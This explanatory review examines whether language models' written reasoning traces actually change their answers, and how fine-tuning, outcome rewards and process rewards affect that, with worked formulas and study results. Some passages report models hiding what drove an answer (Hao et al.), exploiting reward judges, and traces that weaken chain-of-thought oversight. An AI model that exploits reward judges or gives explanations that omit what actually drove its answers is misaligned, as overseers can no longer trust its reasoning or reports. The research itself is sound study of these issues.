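# Training incentives that make a model's reasoning change its answers

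## Reasoning traces, how they are trained, and what it means for them to change an answer

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now train many of these models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trace has causal influence to the degree that changing it, while keeping the question the same, would change the answer. If changing the trace would make little or no difference to the answer, the reasoning is decorative. Developers can train a model to write traces in several ways, each of which rewards something different, and the choice may affect how much the traces influence the answers.

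*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which altering a model's reasoning trace changed its answer to the same question. The question said that 30% of all "Huhulians" own at least one television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2%, and chose 7.2% from a list of five options. The researchers then replaced one sentence of the trace with a mistaken one that gave the 24% figure as 20%, and let the model continue from there. The model calculated 6%, which was not on the list, and chose 4.67%.

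A more capable model might get the same question and write the same correct lines. If those lines are deleted and the model has to answer immediately, it still picks 7.2%, because its network can do such a small multiplication without writing anything down. Someone comparing the two transcripts could not tell which model's answer depended on its trace.

### Two routes from question to answer

The two cases differ in how the question influences the answer. On the mediated path, the question shapes the trace, which then shapes the answer. On the direct path, the question influences the answer through the network's internal computation, whatever the trace contains. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that can draw on every earlier token when computing each new one. When a transformer produces the answer, its inputs include both the question and the trace, so both paths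 are always open, though how much each contributes varies.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested the two paths separately. To test the mediated path they replaced the trace with random reasoning. To test the direct path they added a remark to the question suggesting a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave opposite results on two kinds of arithmetic:

| GPT-4's accuracy | Its own trace | Random trace | Wrong suggestion in the question |
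|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% |
| Multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% |

On addition problems, the content of the trace hardly affected accuracy, but a misleading question lowered it. On multiplication problems, accuracy collapsed without a sensible trace, and a misleading question did not lower it. The same model, with the same training, can therefore produce reasoning that influences its answers on one task but hardly affects them on another, so any comparison of training methods has to use the same task.

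Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, put a number on each path with causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. They start from a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a trace explaining that the two represent different things. They then prepare a companion question about Poseidon and Neptune, with a trace explaining that both are gods of the sea. Asking the Neptune question while keeping the Vulcan trace measures the direct effect. Keeping the Vulcan question and pasting in the Neptune trace measures the indirect effect, the one that runs through the trace. In both cases the effect is a loss of accuracy:

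direct effect = accuracy(original question, original trace) − accuracy(new question, original trace)

indirect effect = accuracy(original question, original trace) − accuracy(original question, new trace)

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 points and a direct effect of 1. GPT-4, the stronger model, had an indirect effect of 21 and a direct effect of 30. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the same split to hints inserted into a question, and measures how much of a hint's effect passes through a trace that never mentions the hint.

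Influence also comes in degrees, because a model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software picks from that distribution. An experimenter can therefore stop a trace at any point, ask for the answer, and measure the probability of each option. If the probability of the option the model finally chooses rises from 0.25 before the trace to 0.95 after it, the trace has had a large influence, whereas if it was already 0.95, the trace could raise it only slightly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), a score that averages shifts of this kind over a whole trace. The shifts can be very uneven. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that the probability of the final answer often jumps in a single step,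 well before the trace ends, and that the steps after the jump don't change it.

### How models learn to write traces

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples. The developer supplies questions with written-out solutions, and training adjusts the network to make each token of a solution more probable given the tokens before it. Training treats the reasoning and the answer the same way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, expresses several training methods with one formula, which gives every SFT example a weight of 1.

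Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on traces that another model wrote, usually a stronger one. DeepSeek used it to pass its R1 model's abilities on to smaller Qwen and Llama models. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with R1, and they outperformed small models that the company trained directly with reinforcement learning.

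In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a reward determines which of them become more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against test cases. A common algorithm for the purpose is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

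advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four responses and only the second is wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Training then makes every token of the right responses more probable and every token of the wrong one less probable, while a cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model limit the changes. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the question would have given no training signal. Groups are larger in practice, and DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1.

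An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. Alongside the reward for correct answers, DeepSeek used a format reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between designated tags. A response therefore had to contain a trace, but its content could be anything. During training, the responses grew much longer, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The longer traces may well have caused the better answers, but these two trends alone cannot rule out that the network also became better at answering directly.

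A process reward scores the individual steps of the reasoning, usually with a second model trained to judge them. In the GRPO version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, −0.5 and +0.2, tokens in the first step get +0.7, those in the second −0.3, and those in the third +0.2. A process reward can therefore penalise one bad step, whereas an outcome reward reinforces or discourages the whole response. DeepSeek did not use such judges for R1-Zero because it had observed that, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors. Even a flawless judge would measure the quality of the steps, not whether the answer depended on them.

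A few researchers reward that dependence directly. Yu and colleagues add their CIR score to the outcome reward, and Paul and colleagues train a small model to answer the same question differently when it receives a different trace.

### Influence and four properties often confused with it

A trace can be influential without being faithful, correct, readable or useful. It is faithful if it accurately reports what drove the answer, correct if its steps are valid, readable if a person or another model can follow it, and useful if the model gets more answers right with it than without it.

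The term "faithfulness" causes the most trouble, partly because the literature uses it both for a trace's influence on the answer and for whether the trace acknowledges what influenced the answer. Paul and colleagues, for example, define it as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps, which is influence. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) show why the two need separate words. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and looked at the cases where the model switched to that option. In a small distilled model, the traces were often influential but unfaithful, because they raised the probability of the suggested option step by step and never acknowledged the cue. In QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, some traces faithfully credited the cue but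 had little influence, because the probability of the suggested option was high before the first step and barely moved.

A model's later explanation of its answer can also leave out reasoning that changed the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, and inserted a line into the trace saying to leave out Einstein because of hatred of humans. Over 50 such questions, the share of DeepSeek-R1's lists that contained the expected name fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the model gave the inserted reason in only 5.1% of cases. This test probably shows the trace's influence at its largest, because the inserted line amounts to an order and the questions have no right answer.

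Whether a trace is correct is easier to separate from whether it changes the answer. The altered Huhulian trace was wrong and still changed the answer. A trace can also be correct and have no effect, as when a model writes out a sum for a question it could answer without doing so. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) accordingly treats a trace's validity and faithfulness as separate research targets.

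Readability can conflict with performance. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language, accepting slightly lower performance to make traces readable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg and Sridhar, 2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces from twelve reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the tasks. Traces from the best-performing models ranked among the least helpful.

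A trace can change many answers without changing the score, if it corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong. Lanham and colleagues found that writing a trace raised accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil-service examination, only from 42% to 43%. Yet LogiQA's traces had the second-largest influence on answers among their eight tasks.

Evidence for one property is therefore weak evidence for another, as *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) argues. In one experiment, a model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal associated with spotting a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, so the signal had some causal effect on the verdict. A panel of language models with access to the reference answer then graded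 the same model's written analyses. The panel's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always giving the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time.

### Two tests, and where the question came from

Most of the evidence on whether a trace influences the answer comes from two tests. In early answering, the experimenter cuts the trace off partway, makes the model answer immediately, and checks whether the answer matches the one it gave after the full trace. In the other test, the experimenter edits the trace without changing the question and checks whether the answer changes.

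Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, introduced both tests in 2023. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks, and cut each trace short after each sentence in turn. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on school science questions. When they inserted mistakes instead, the tasks ranked in almost the same order. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. The most likely explanation is that a trace adds little when a model can already answer without it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference in much newer reasoning models. Their answers to easy recall questions were largely settled early in the trace, while their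 answers to graduate-level science questions developed gradually.

The traces in the 2023 study averaged four sentences, and the model that wrote them was trained on human ratings of its responses, not by a program that checked its answers. Lanham and colleagues noted that other kinds of training might give different results and left the question to later work. There are good reasons to expect a difference, since training can strengthen a model's ability to answer without using the trace, so that a trace that once determined the answer no longer affects it, even if the wording stays the same. Training can also teach a model to work out in writing what its network cannot compute in one pass.

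The first direct comparisons differ on whether reasoning affects a model's answers more after RLVR or after distillation. Fu and colleagues report that RLVR strengthens the link from trace to answer and that distillation does not. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models change their answers after reasoning far more often than models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of this difference may come from the tests rather than the training. Fu and colleagues replaced traces with random ones, mostly on mathematics and formal logic, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked answer probabilities through intact traces, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions.

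## What each training signal rewards in theory

Each training method adjusts the model to increase some quantity, and the formula for that quantity partly shows whether the method rewards answers that use the reasoning trace. An outcome reward does so on some tasks but not others. Imitation and process rewards favour certain traces whether or not the answer uses them.

### How an outcome reward reaches the trace

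Suppose a model receives a question q, writes a trace t and then gives an answer. Let p(t|q) be the probability that it writes t, and let V(q,t) be the probability that its answer is right once it has written t. Its average reward is a sum over all possible traces:

average reward = Σ p(t|q) × V(q,t)

Reinforcement learning moves the network's parameters along the gradient (∇), the direction in which this average rises fastest. The product rule of calculus splits the gradient in two:

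∇(average reward) = Σ ∇p(t|q) × V(q,t) + Σ p(t|q) × ∇V(q,t)

The sum containing ∇p(t|q) is the trace part, which favours the traces that most often lead to a right answer. The sum containing ∇V(q,t) is the answer part, which makes right answers more probable after the traces the model already writes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same two terms in *Native Reasoning Models* for a reward that uses the model's probability of the reference answer instead of a right-or-wrong check.

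Suppose that V has the same value, c, for every trace. The trace part becomes c × Σ ∇p(t|q), which is c times the gradient of the sum of all the trace probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the trace part vanishes. The outcome reward then does not favour any trace over another. Other factors still shape the trace: chance differences between sampled responses, any reward for format, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and side effects of the answer part, since the same parameters produce both.

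The reasoning may still affect the answer when this value is zero. A model that writes the same correct calculation every time and takes its answer from it has a constant V, but editing the calculation would change the answer. V also depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it stays the same when a trace replaces one wrong answer with another. If V does differ between two traces for the same question, the trace has a causal influence on the answer.

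### An easy task and a hard one

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out the consequences for GRPO. They sort the traces for a question into good and bad ones. Let p be the share of good traces, α the accuracy after a good trace, β the accuracy after a bad one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are:

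good trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

bad trace: −p(α − β) / σ

A model might get an easy task right 90% of the time whatever it writes in its trace, while on a hard task a good trace might raise its accuracy from 10% to 90%.

| Task | Share of good traces | Overall accuracy | Average advantage, good trace | Average advantage, bad trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 25% | 30% | +1.31 | −0.44 |
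| Hard | 50% | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Hard | 95% | 86% | +0.12 | −2.19 |

On the easy task σ is 0.3, so each right response gets an advantage of +0.33 and each wrong one gets −3. A good trace leads to a right answer nine times out of ten, so its average advantage is zero (0.9 × 0.33 − 0.1 × 3). A bad trace leads to a right answer equally often, so its average is also zero. Individual updates still make traces more or less likely, but these changes cancel out over many samples.

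On the hard task, the share of good traces grows from the start. The push on good traces weakens as their share grows, because the group's average reward rises toward theirs. At a 95% share, the push is only +0.12, even though the answers still depend on the traces just as much. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β and conclude that RLVR encourages correct reasoning. That assumption is reasonable for hard mathematics, but it excludes the tasks where decorative reasoning is most likely.

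Credit within a trace works the same way. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove that each token's average credit equals how much it changes the chance of success. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, but averaged over many samples, this advantage matches the token's credit up to a scaling factor. If the chance of a right answer goes from 10% to 12% after the first line of a trace, then to 88% after the second, and stays there, the second line gets 76 points of credit and everything after it gets none. On average, an outcome reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages the idle steps that Scalena and colleagues found after the jump in the answer's probability.

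A tighter token limit should favour reasoning methods that make more progress per token. Pang and Wang tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to find inputs that a given string function would turn into a given output. The model could work backwards through the function or try whole strings by brute force. As expected, cutting the limit from 8,000 to 5,000 tokens made working backwards more common. This approach carried over poorly to new problems. With the 8,000-token limit, the model worked backwards on 85% of problems like those it had trained on, but on fewer than half of the problems in three harder sets.

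The outcome reward for a correct answer is the same whether the model takes the mediated path or the direct one. The trace part makes good traces more common on the hard task, but the answer part can raise β by teaching the network to answer without a good trace. If β climbs from 10% to 85%, the gap shrinks to 5 points, and with half the traces good, the average advantage of a good trace falls from +0.80 to +0.08. Accuracy keeps rising while the pressure on the trace fades. Yu and colleagues report a sign of this on ReasoningGym, a collection of program-generated puzzles. Where traces had little influence, training the model to answer without reasoning raised accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning.

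V can also be flat because none of the traces a model writes help. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where this can happen. The model is given the links of two separate chains and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no fixed-depth transformer can always do this in one step, but a single-layer transformer can do it by writing out the chain link by link.

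An outcome reward alone provably teaches a simplified single-layer transformer to follow the chain, provided that enough training examples start near the end. If all of them start far away, the model almost always jumps between the chains along the way. Its chance of answering correctly is then about even whatever step it takes next, and its traces barely change even over exponentially long training. An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations gave a similar result. Training only on the hardest problems led to 52.9% accuracy on them, compared with 96.2% for a mixture of all difficulties and 91.6% for a mixture without the hardest third.

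*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different mathematical model. RLVR reinforces an intermediate step only to the extent that the step raises the chance of final success. When the right steps don't raise that chance, training can settle on a wrong sequence.

### What imitation leaves open

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of an example's trace and answer, and this quantity also has two terms:

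log p(example trace | question) + log p(example answer | question, example trace)

The trace term rewards producing a trace that resembles the example's. V does not appear in this term, so it is equally strong on the easy task and the hard one. The answer term rewards predicting the answer after the example's trace, whether the network reads the answer off the trace or works it out from the question. If every example trace leads to its answer, both methods can fit the data equally well, and the result depends on which one the network learns more easily.

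Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a small test of whether a model works out its answer from its reasoning trace or directly from the question. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on two million arithmetic problems of a fixed form, modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. In 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, for example, the middle expression is the trace. A network can reach the answer with one operation from the trace or two from the question.

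The researchers then corrupted some of the examples but left the answers unchanged. For prompt noise, they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the question with a random number. For reasoning noise, they did the same to the first number of the trace. To see which path a network had learned, they replaced the first number of its trace with a random one and checked whether the answer changed.

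The answers followed the trace when the data was clean or the reasoning had little noise, even though the direct path would have fitted clean data just as well. The trace's influence fell steeply once reasoning noise passed a critical level, which depended on the amount of prompt noise.

With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, a single network switched from stepwise to skip-step computation during training. At first it took the answer from the trace and reached about 90% accuracy, roughly the most that traces with 10% noise allow. It then entered a mixed stage, spreading its guesses almost evenly over all the numbers whenever the question and trace disagreed. Finally it ignored the trace and worked from the question, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. With 10% noise of both kinds, the network stayed in the mixed stage. With 10% prompt noise and only 1% reasoning noise, it kept computing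 stepwise.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute the early preference for the trace to simplicity, since one operation is easier to learn than two. When they lengthened the question so that skipping the trace took three operations, the networks tolerated more reasoning noise before they switched to skip-step computation. They also changed the modulus to 29 in that test, so the extra operation may not account for the whole difference. Swapping the positions of question and trace also supports their explanation, because the answer still came from the simpler expression. Greater capacity weakened the preference, as a five-layer network switched much sooner than a three-layer one.

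Distillation data could contain the same mix of wrong steps and right answers if developers filter traces only by their final answers. Longer fine-tuning on such data might then weaken the trace's influence on the answer. The study's thresholds are unlikely to carry over to large models, because it used tiny networks, single-step traces and no reinforcement learning.

### Rewards for good steps and for improvement

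A process reward provides a training signal for the trace even where V is flat. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) derives the gradient when every step is rewarded, and V does not appear in it.

Suppose a judge scores good traces 1 and bad traces 0 on the easy task, and half the traces are good. After normalisation, good traces have an advantage of +1 and bad ones −1, so the model learns to write sound reasoning. Accuracy stays at 90% whatever the trace contains, and the reasoning may still have no effect on the model's answers. On the hard task, the judge favours the same traces as the outcome reward, but with less noise.

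He, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ceiling of a Task* that a judge scoring a trace in a single pass can check a step only if that step follows by simple computation from the question and a few earlier steps. If the trace leaves out a long stretch of work, the judge would have to redo that work to grade the result.

Another option is to reward a trace for how much it improves on answering without one. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a reward of this kind, based on the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. In the notation above, it amounts to:

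reward = max(0, V(q,t) − V(q, no trace))

On the easy task, every trace receives a reward of zero, so the reward provides no signal for training the trace. On the hard task, if the model is right 10% of the time without a trace, a good trace receives a reward of 0.8 and a bad one receives zero.

Subtracting accuracy without a trace leaves the average trace part unchanged, because that accuracy is fixed for each question and a constant V makes the average trace part zero. For any one question, this reward therefore favours much the same traces as an outcome reward does, except that the cut-off at zero gives a trace that lowers accuracy the same score as a useless one. If training could also lower accuracy without a trace, a model could get a higher reward by getting worse at answering without one.

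### What an accurate verdict implies about the reasoning

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) ask what must be true of a reasoning trace once training has succeeded. Their model is a verifier that reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the final answer. They train it with GRPO and reward only the verdict.

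Their analysis measures uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for an even choice between right and wrong. Let H be the uncertainty about the correct verdict that remains given the network's internal representation before it starts reasoning. Let e be the verifier's final error rate, and h(e) the uncertainty of an event with probability e. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives:

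information about the verdict in the trace ≥ H − h(e)

The verifier reaches its verdict from the initial representation and the trace together. If the verdict is usually right and the representation alone could not have supplied it, the trace must have contributed the missing information. That contribution is at least H − h(e) bits, where H is the uncertainty about the correct verdict given the representation and h(e) is the binary entropy of the verifier's error rate e. If the representation leaves the two verdicts equally likely and the verifier errs 10% of the time, H is 1, h(e) is 0.47, and the trace must carry at least 0.53 bits. If the representation already allows a correct verdict 90% of the time, H is also 0.47 and the bound is zero, so the trace need not carry any information.

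A further inequality extends this to the individual steps by subtracting the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if one also knew which steps were valid. If that uncertainty is 0.2 bits, the trace in the example must carry at least 0.33 bits about the validity of the steps.

The bound becomes weak or vacuous if the verdict can already be predicted from the initial representation, if the verifier is still often wrong, or if the validity of the steps carries little information about the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to express the information as step-by-step checking.

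There is also a deeper difficulty: in the strict information-theoretic sense, H would be zero. The text of the problem and the solution determines whether the solution is right, and a transformer can use that text again when it gives its verdict. The argument works only if H stands for what the network cannot work out in a single pass. Fan and colleagues do appeal to that limit, but it is a limit on computation, which Fano's inequality does not address.

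Their experiments nevertheless fit the general idea. They trained verifiers on 3,200 solutions, using only whether each final answer was right. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and the Thinking version's rose from 60.3 to 85.2. When the Instruct model gave its labels without reasoning first, it gained 0.7 points instead of 13.9. But without reasoning its outputs hardly varied, which left reinforcement learning few differences to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the information in the trace. Gains were smaller on tool-use tasks, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. An agent can fail those tasks by not taking a necessary action, so the validity of its visible steps is a weaker guide to the outcome.

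Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how the method can fail. Its verdicts improved rapidly, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it had learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without checking the steps properly.

The findings also may not apply to models that solve problems. When the researchers used ordinary RLVR to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a solver, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. They did not alter a verifier's reasoning to see whether the verdict changed, so their evidence is more about what information a trace contains than about how the trace affects the verdict.

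### Influence should follow need

He and colleagues supply the computational argument that Fano's inequality lacks. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed number of passes through a network can reach, however long the input. They then prove that if someone replaces a transformer's trace with text that does not depend on the trace's content, such as filler, accuracy drops to the ceiling or below. This holds however the developer trained the model:

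loss of accuracy ≥ accuracy with the trace − ceiling

Researchers tested this on a task equivalent to following an object through a series of rotations, after which it can be in any of 60 orientations. On long series, a model that doesn't use a reasoning trace can do no better than guessing, which gives 1.7% accuracy. Small transformers trained to write out each intermediate orientation reached 100% accuracy, but fell to between 1.5% and 1.9% when the researchers replaced their traces. After further training with outcome rewards on series of 32 rotations, models scored 71% to 80% with their traces and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

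The limit on what a network can compute without a trace depends on the network as well as the task. A two-layer network could follow about 8 rotations without one, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow long, so it doesn't give the limit for any particular exam. It also gives only a minimum for how much a model relies on its trace, because the model may use the trace for something it could have computed directly.

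The main prediction for outcome rewards is that a trace's influence on the answer should increase with the gap between the accuracy a network reaches with a trace and the accuracy it could reach without one after equal training. Accuracy without a trace before training is a poorer guide, because the answer part of the gradient can close an initial gap. If the gap stays wide, influence should persist or grow. If training closes it, influence may fall as accuracy rises or stay at the level earlier training left. Larger networks should produce decorative reasoning on harder tasks than smaller networks do. If none of the traces a model samples helps, training should hardly change its traces.

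Models that learn by imitation should write traces like their teacher's even on easy questions, and those traces should influence answers less as the share of wrong steps in the data rises. Process rewards should improve the steps on easy tasks without making the answers depend on them. Rewarding a trace for how much it improves on answering without one should have little effect on easy tasks, unless it works by making direct answers worse. The clearest evidence against this account would be an outcome reward that, by itself, made answers depend steadily more on traces in tasks that the same network can learn to answer equally well without them.

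## Evidence from reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Outcome rewards may make a reasoning trace influence the answer only when the model can't answer without it. If so, the answers to easy questions should be available early in the trace, and much of the later text should make no difference. Researchers test this by checking the model's answer at many points in a trace, either by making it answer immediately or by inspecting its internal activations. Several groups did this with current reasoning models in 2026, and all of them found traces that continue long after the answer is available. How long they continue depends on the task, the model and how researchers define when a model has settled on an answer.

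### How to read an answer early

To make a model answer early, the experimenter cuts its reasoning short, adds the marker that ends reasoning, and writes the first words of an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues started a data field named "answer" and measured the probability the model gave each letter from A to D. For open questions, Scalena and colleagues added "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model finish the line. Repeating the test after every sentence takes one extra run per sentence.

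A probe is a small classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its activations, without adding text to the trace. Activations are the numbers each layer of a transformer produces as it processes a token. The experimenter records them for many finished traces, labels each trace with the answer the model eventually gave, and trains the probe to predict that label from the activations partway through the trace. On a new trace, the probe gives a running estimate of the final answer.

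The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of a single token's activations for each option. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues' best linear probe predicted the final answer 32% of the time, little better than guessing among four options. An attention probe, which can draw on every token so far, reached 88%. It learns to give each token a relevance score and averages the activations using these weights:

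weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far

Suppose 4 of the first 400 tokens carry information about the answer, and the probe scores them 6 and all the others 0. Since exp(6) is about 403, those 4 tokens get 80% of the total weight, compared with 1% in a plain average. A linear probe reading only the 400th token, which might be a comma, would probably miss the information.

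Boppana and colleagues infer that the model updates its current answer at particular tokens and does not keep it in every token's activations. A linear probe can still work at a fixed position. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) trained one on activations from just before the reasoning starts, and it reliably predicted whether a model would call an external tool.

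A more flexible probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. To test for this, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This test is weak because no probe trained on random labels could beat chance on new questions. Their forced-answer results are better evidence, because they show much the same pattern without using a probe.

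### Easy questions, hard questions and a second reader

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of reading the answer from the same traces: the attention probe, the forced answer, and a prediction by a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text so far. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with 120 billion. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that cover 57 subjects and mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

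On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, while the second model caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved at similar rates. To put a number on the difference, the researchers divided each trace into twentieths and compared how fast the accuracies rose:

gap score = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of second model's accuracy|

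If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over a trace while the second model's rises from 20% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8 and the gap is 0.6. If both rise by 60 points, the gap is zero, even if the probe is more accurate throughout.

| Model and questions | Probe vs second model | Forced answer vs second model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
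| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1 the gap almost disappears on the hard questions, but for GPT-OSS it only falls by about half. Some of the gap on easy questions arises because the second model was instructed to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option, and not to solve the question itself. The probe may also have missed some early answers on GPQA-Diamond, since it was trained on MMLU-Redux and its accuracy on the science questions was only 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. The forced answers avoid this problem and show the same contrast.

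The gap score measures whether the reasoning text reveals the coming answer, which is closer to faithfulness than to influence. Only the forced answers are evidence about influence. When R1 is forced to answer MMLU-Redux questions after writing almost no reasoning, it usually gives the same answer as it does at the end, so the direct path from question to answer is usually enough.

The probes needed more of the trace to predict the answers of smaller models. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. For distilled models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy stayed flat and then rose late, and for the full R1 it was high almost from the start. This fits the prediction that larger networks produce decorative reasoning on harder tasks. However, the distilled models learned by distillation and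 R1 largely by reinforcement learning, so comparing them with R1 doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues reported that distilled models change their answers more often, which could produce part of the pattern. Among the distilled models, average probe accuracy still rose with size, from 55% to 73%.

The second model also marked the steps that contained a correction, a claim of sudden insight or a reconsideration. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Those traces had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. The figures for GPT-OSS were 5.3 and 9.6. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these moments usually reflect real uncertainty.

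Within a trace, whether second thoughts came before or after a shift in the probe's prediction varied with the model, the questions and the length of the window. Scalena and colleagues also found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" appeared about as often after the answer had settled as before. A trace with many second thoughts is more likely to involve real uncertainty, but a single "wait" does not mean that the answer is still unsettled.

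### When a trace settles on its answer

Scalena and colleagues define the moment of commitment as the sentence after which the answer's probability rises the most. They tested the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence of a sudden jump. The definition alone does not show a jump, because every trace has a largest rise, even one in which the probability climbs evenly.

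Gemma 4 often reached this point after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. Before this point, a model often held a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, and later dropped it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, traces with these temporary answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer.

The researchers kept only traces where the model's answer without reasoning was wrong and where the reasoning raised its confidence by at least 0.5. The reasoning therefore affected the answer in every trace in the sample, and the decorative part comes at the end. This selection removes the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found answers at the very start of the reasoning. It may also be why Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than task difficulty.

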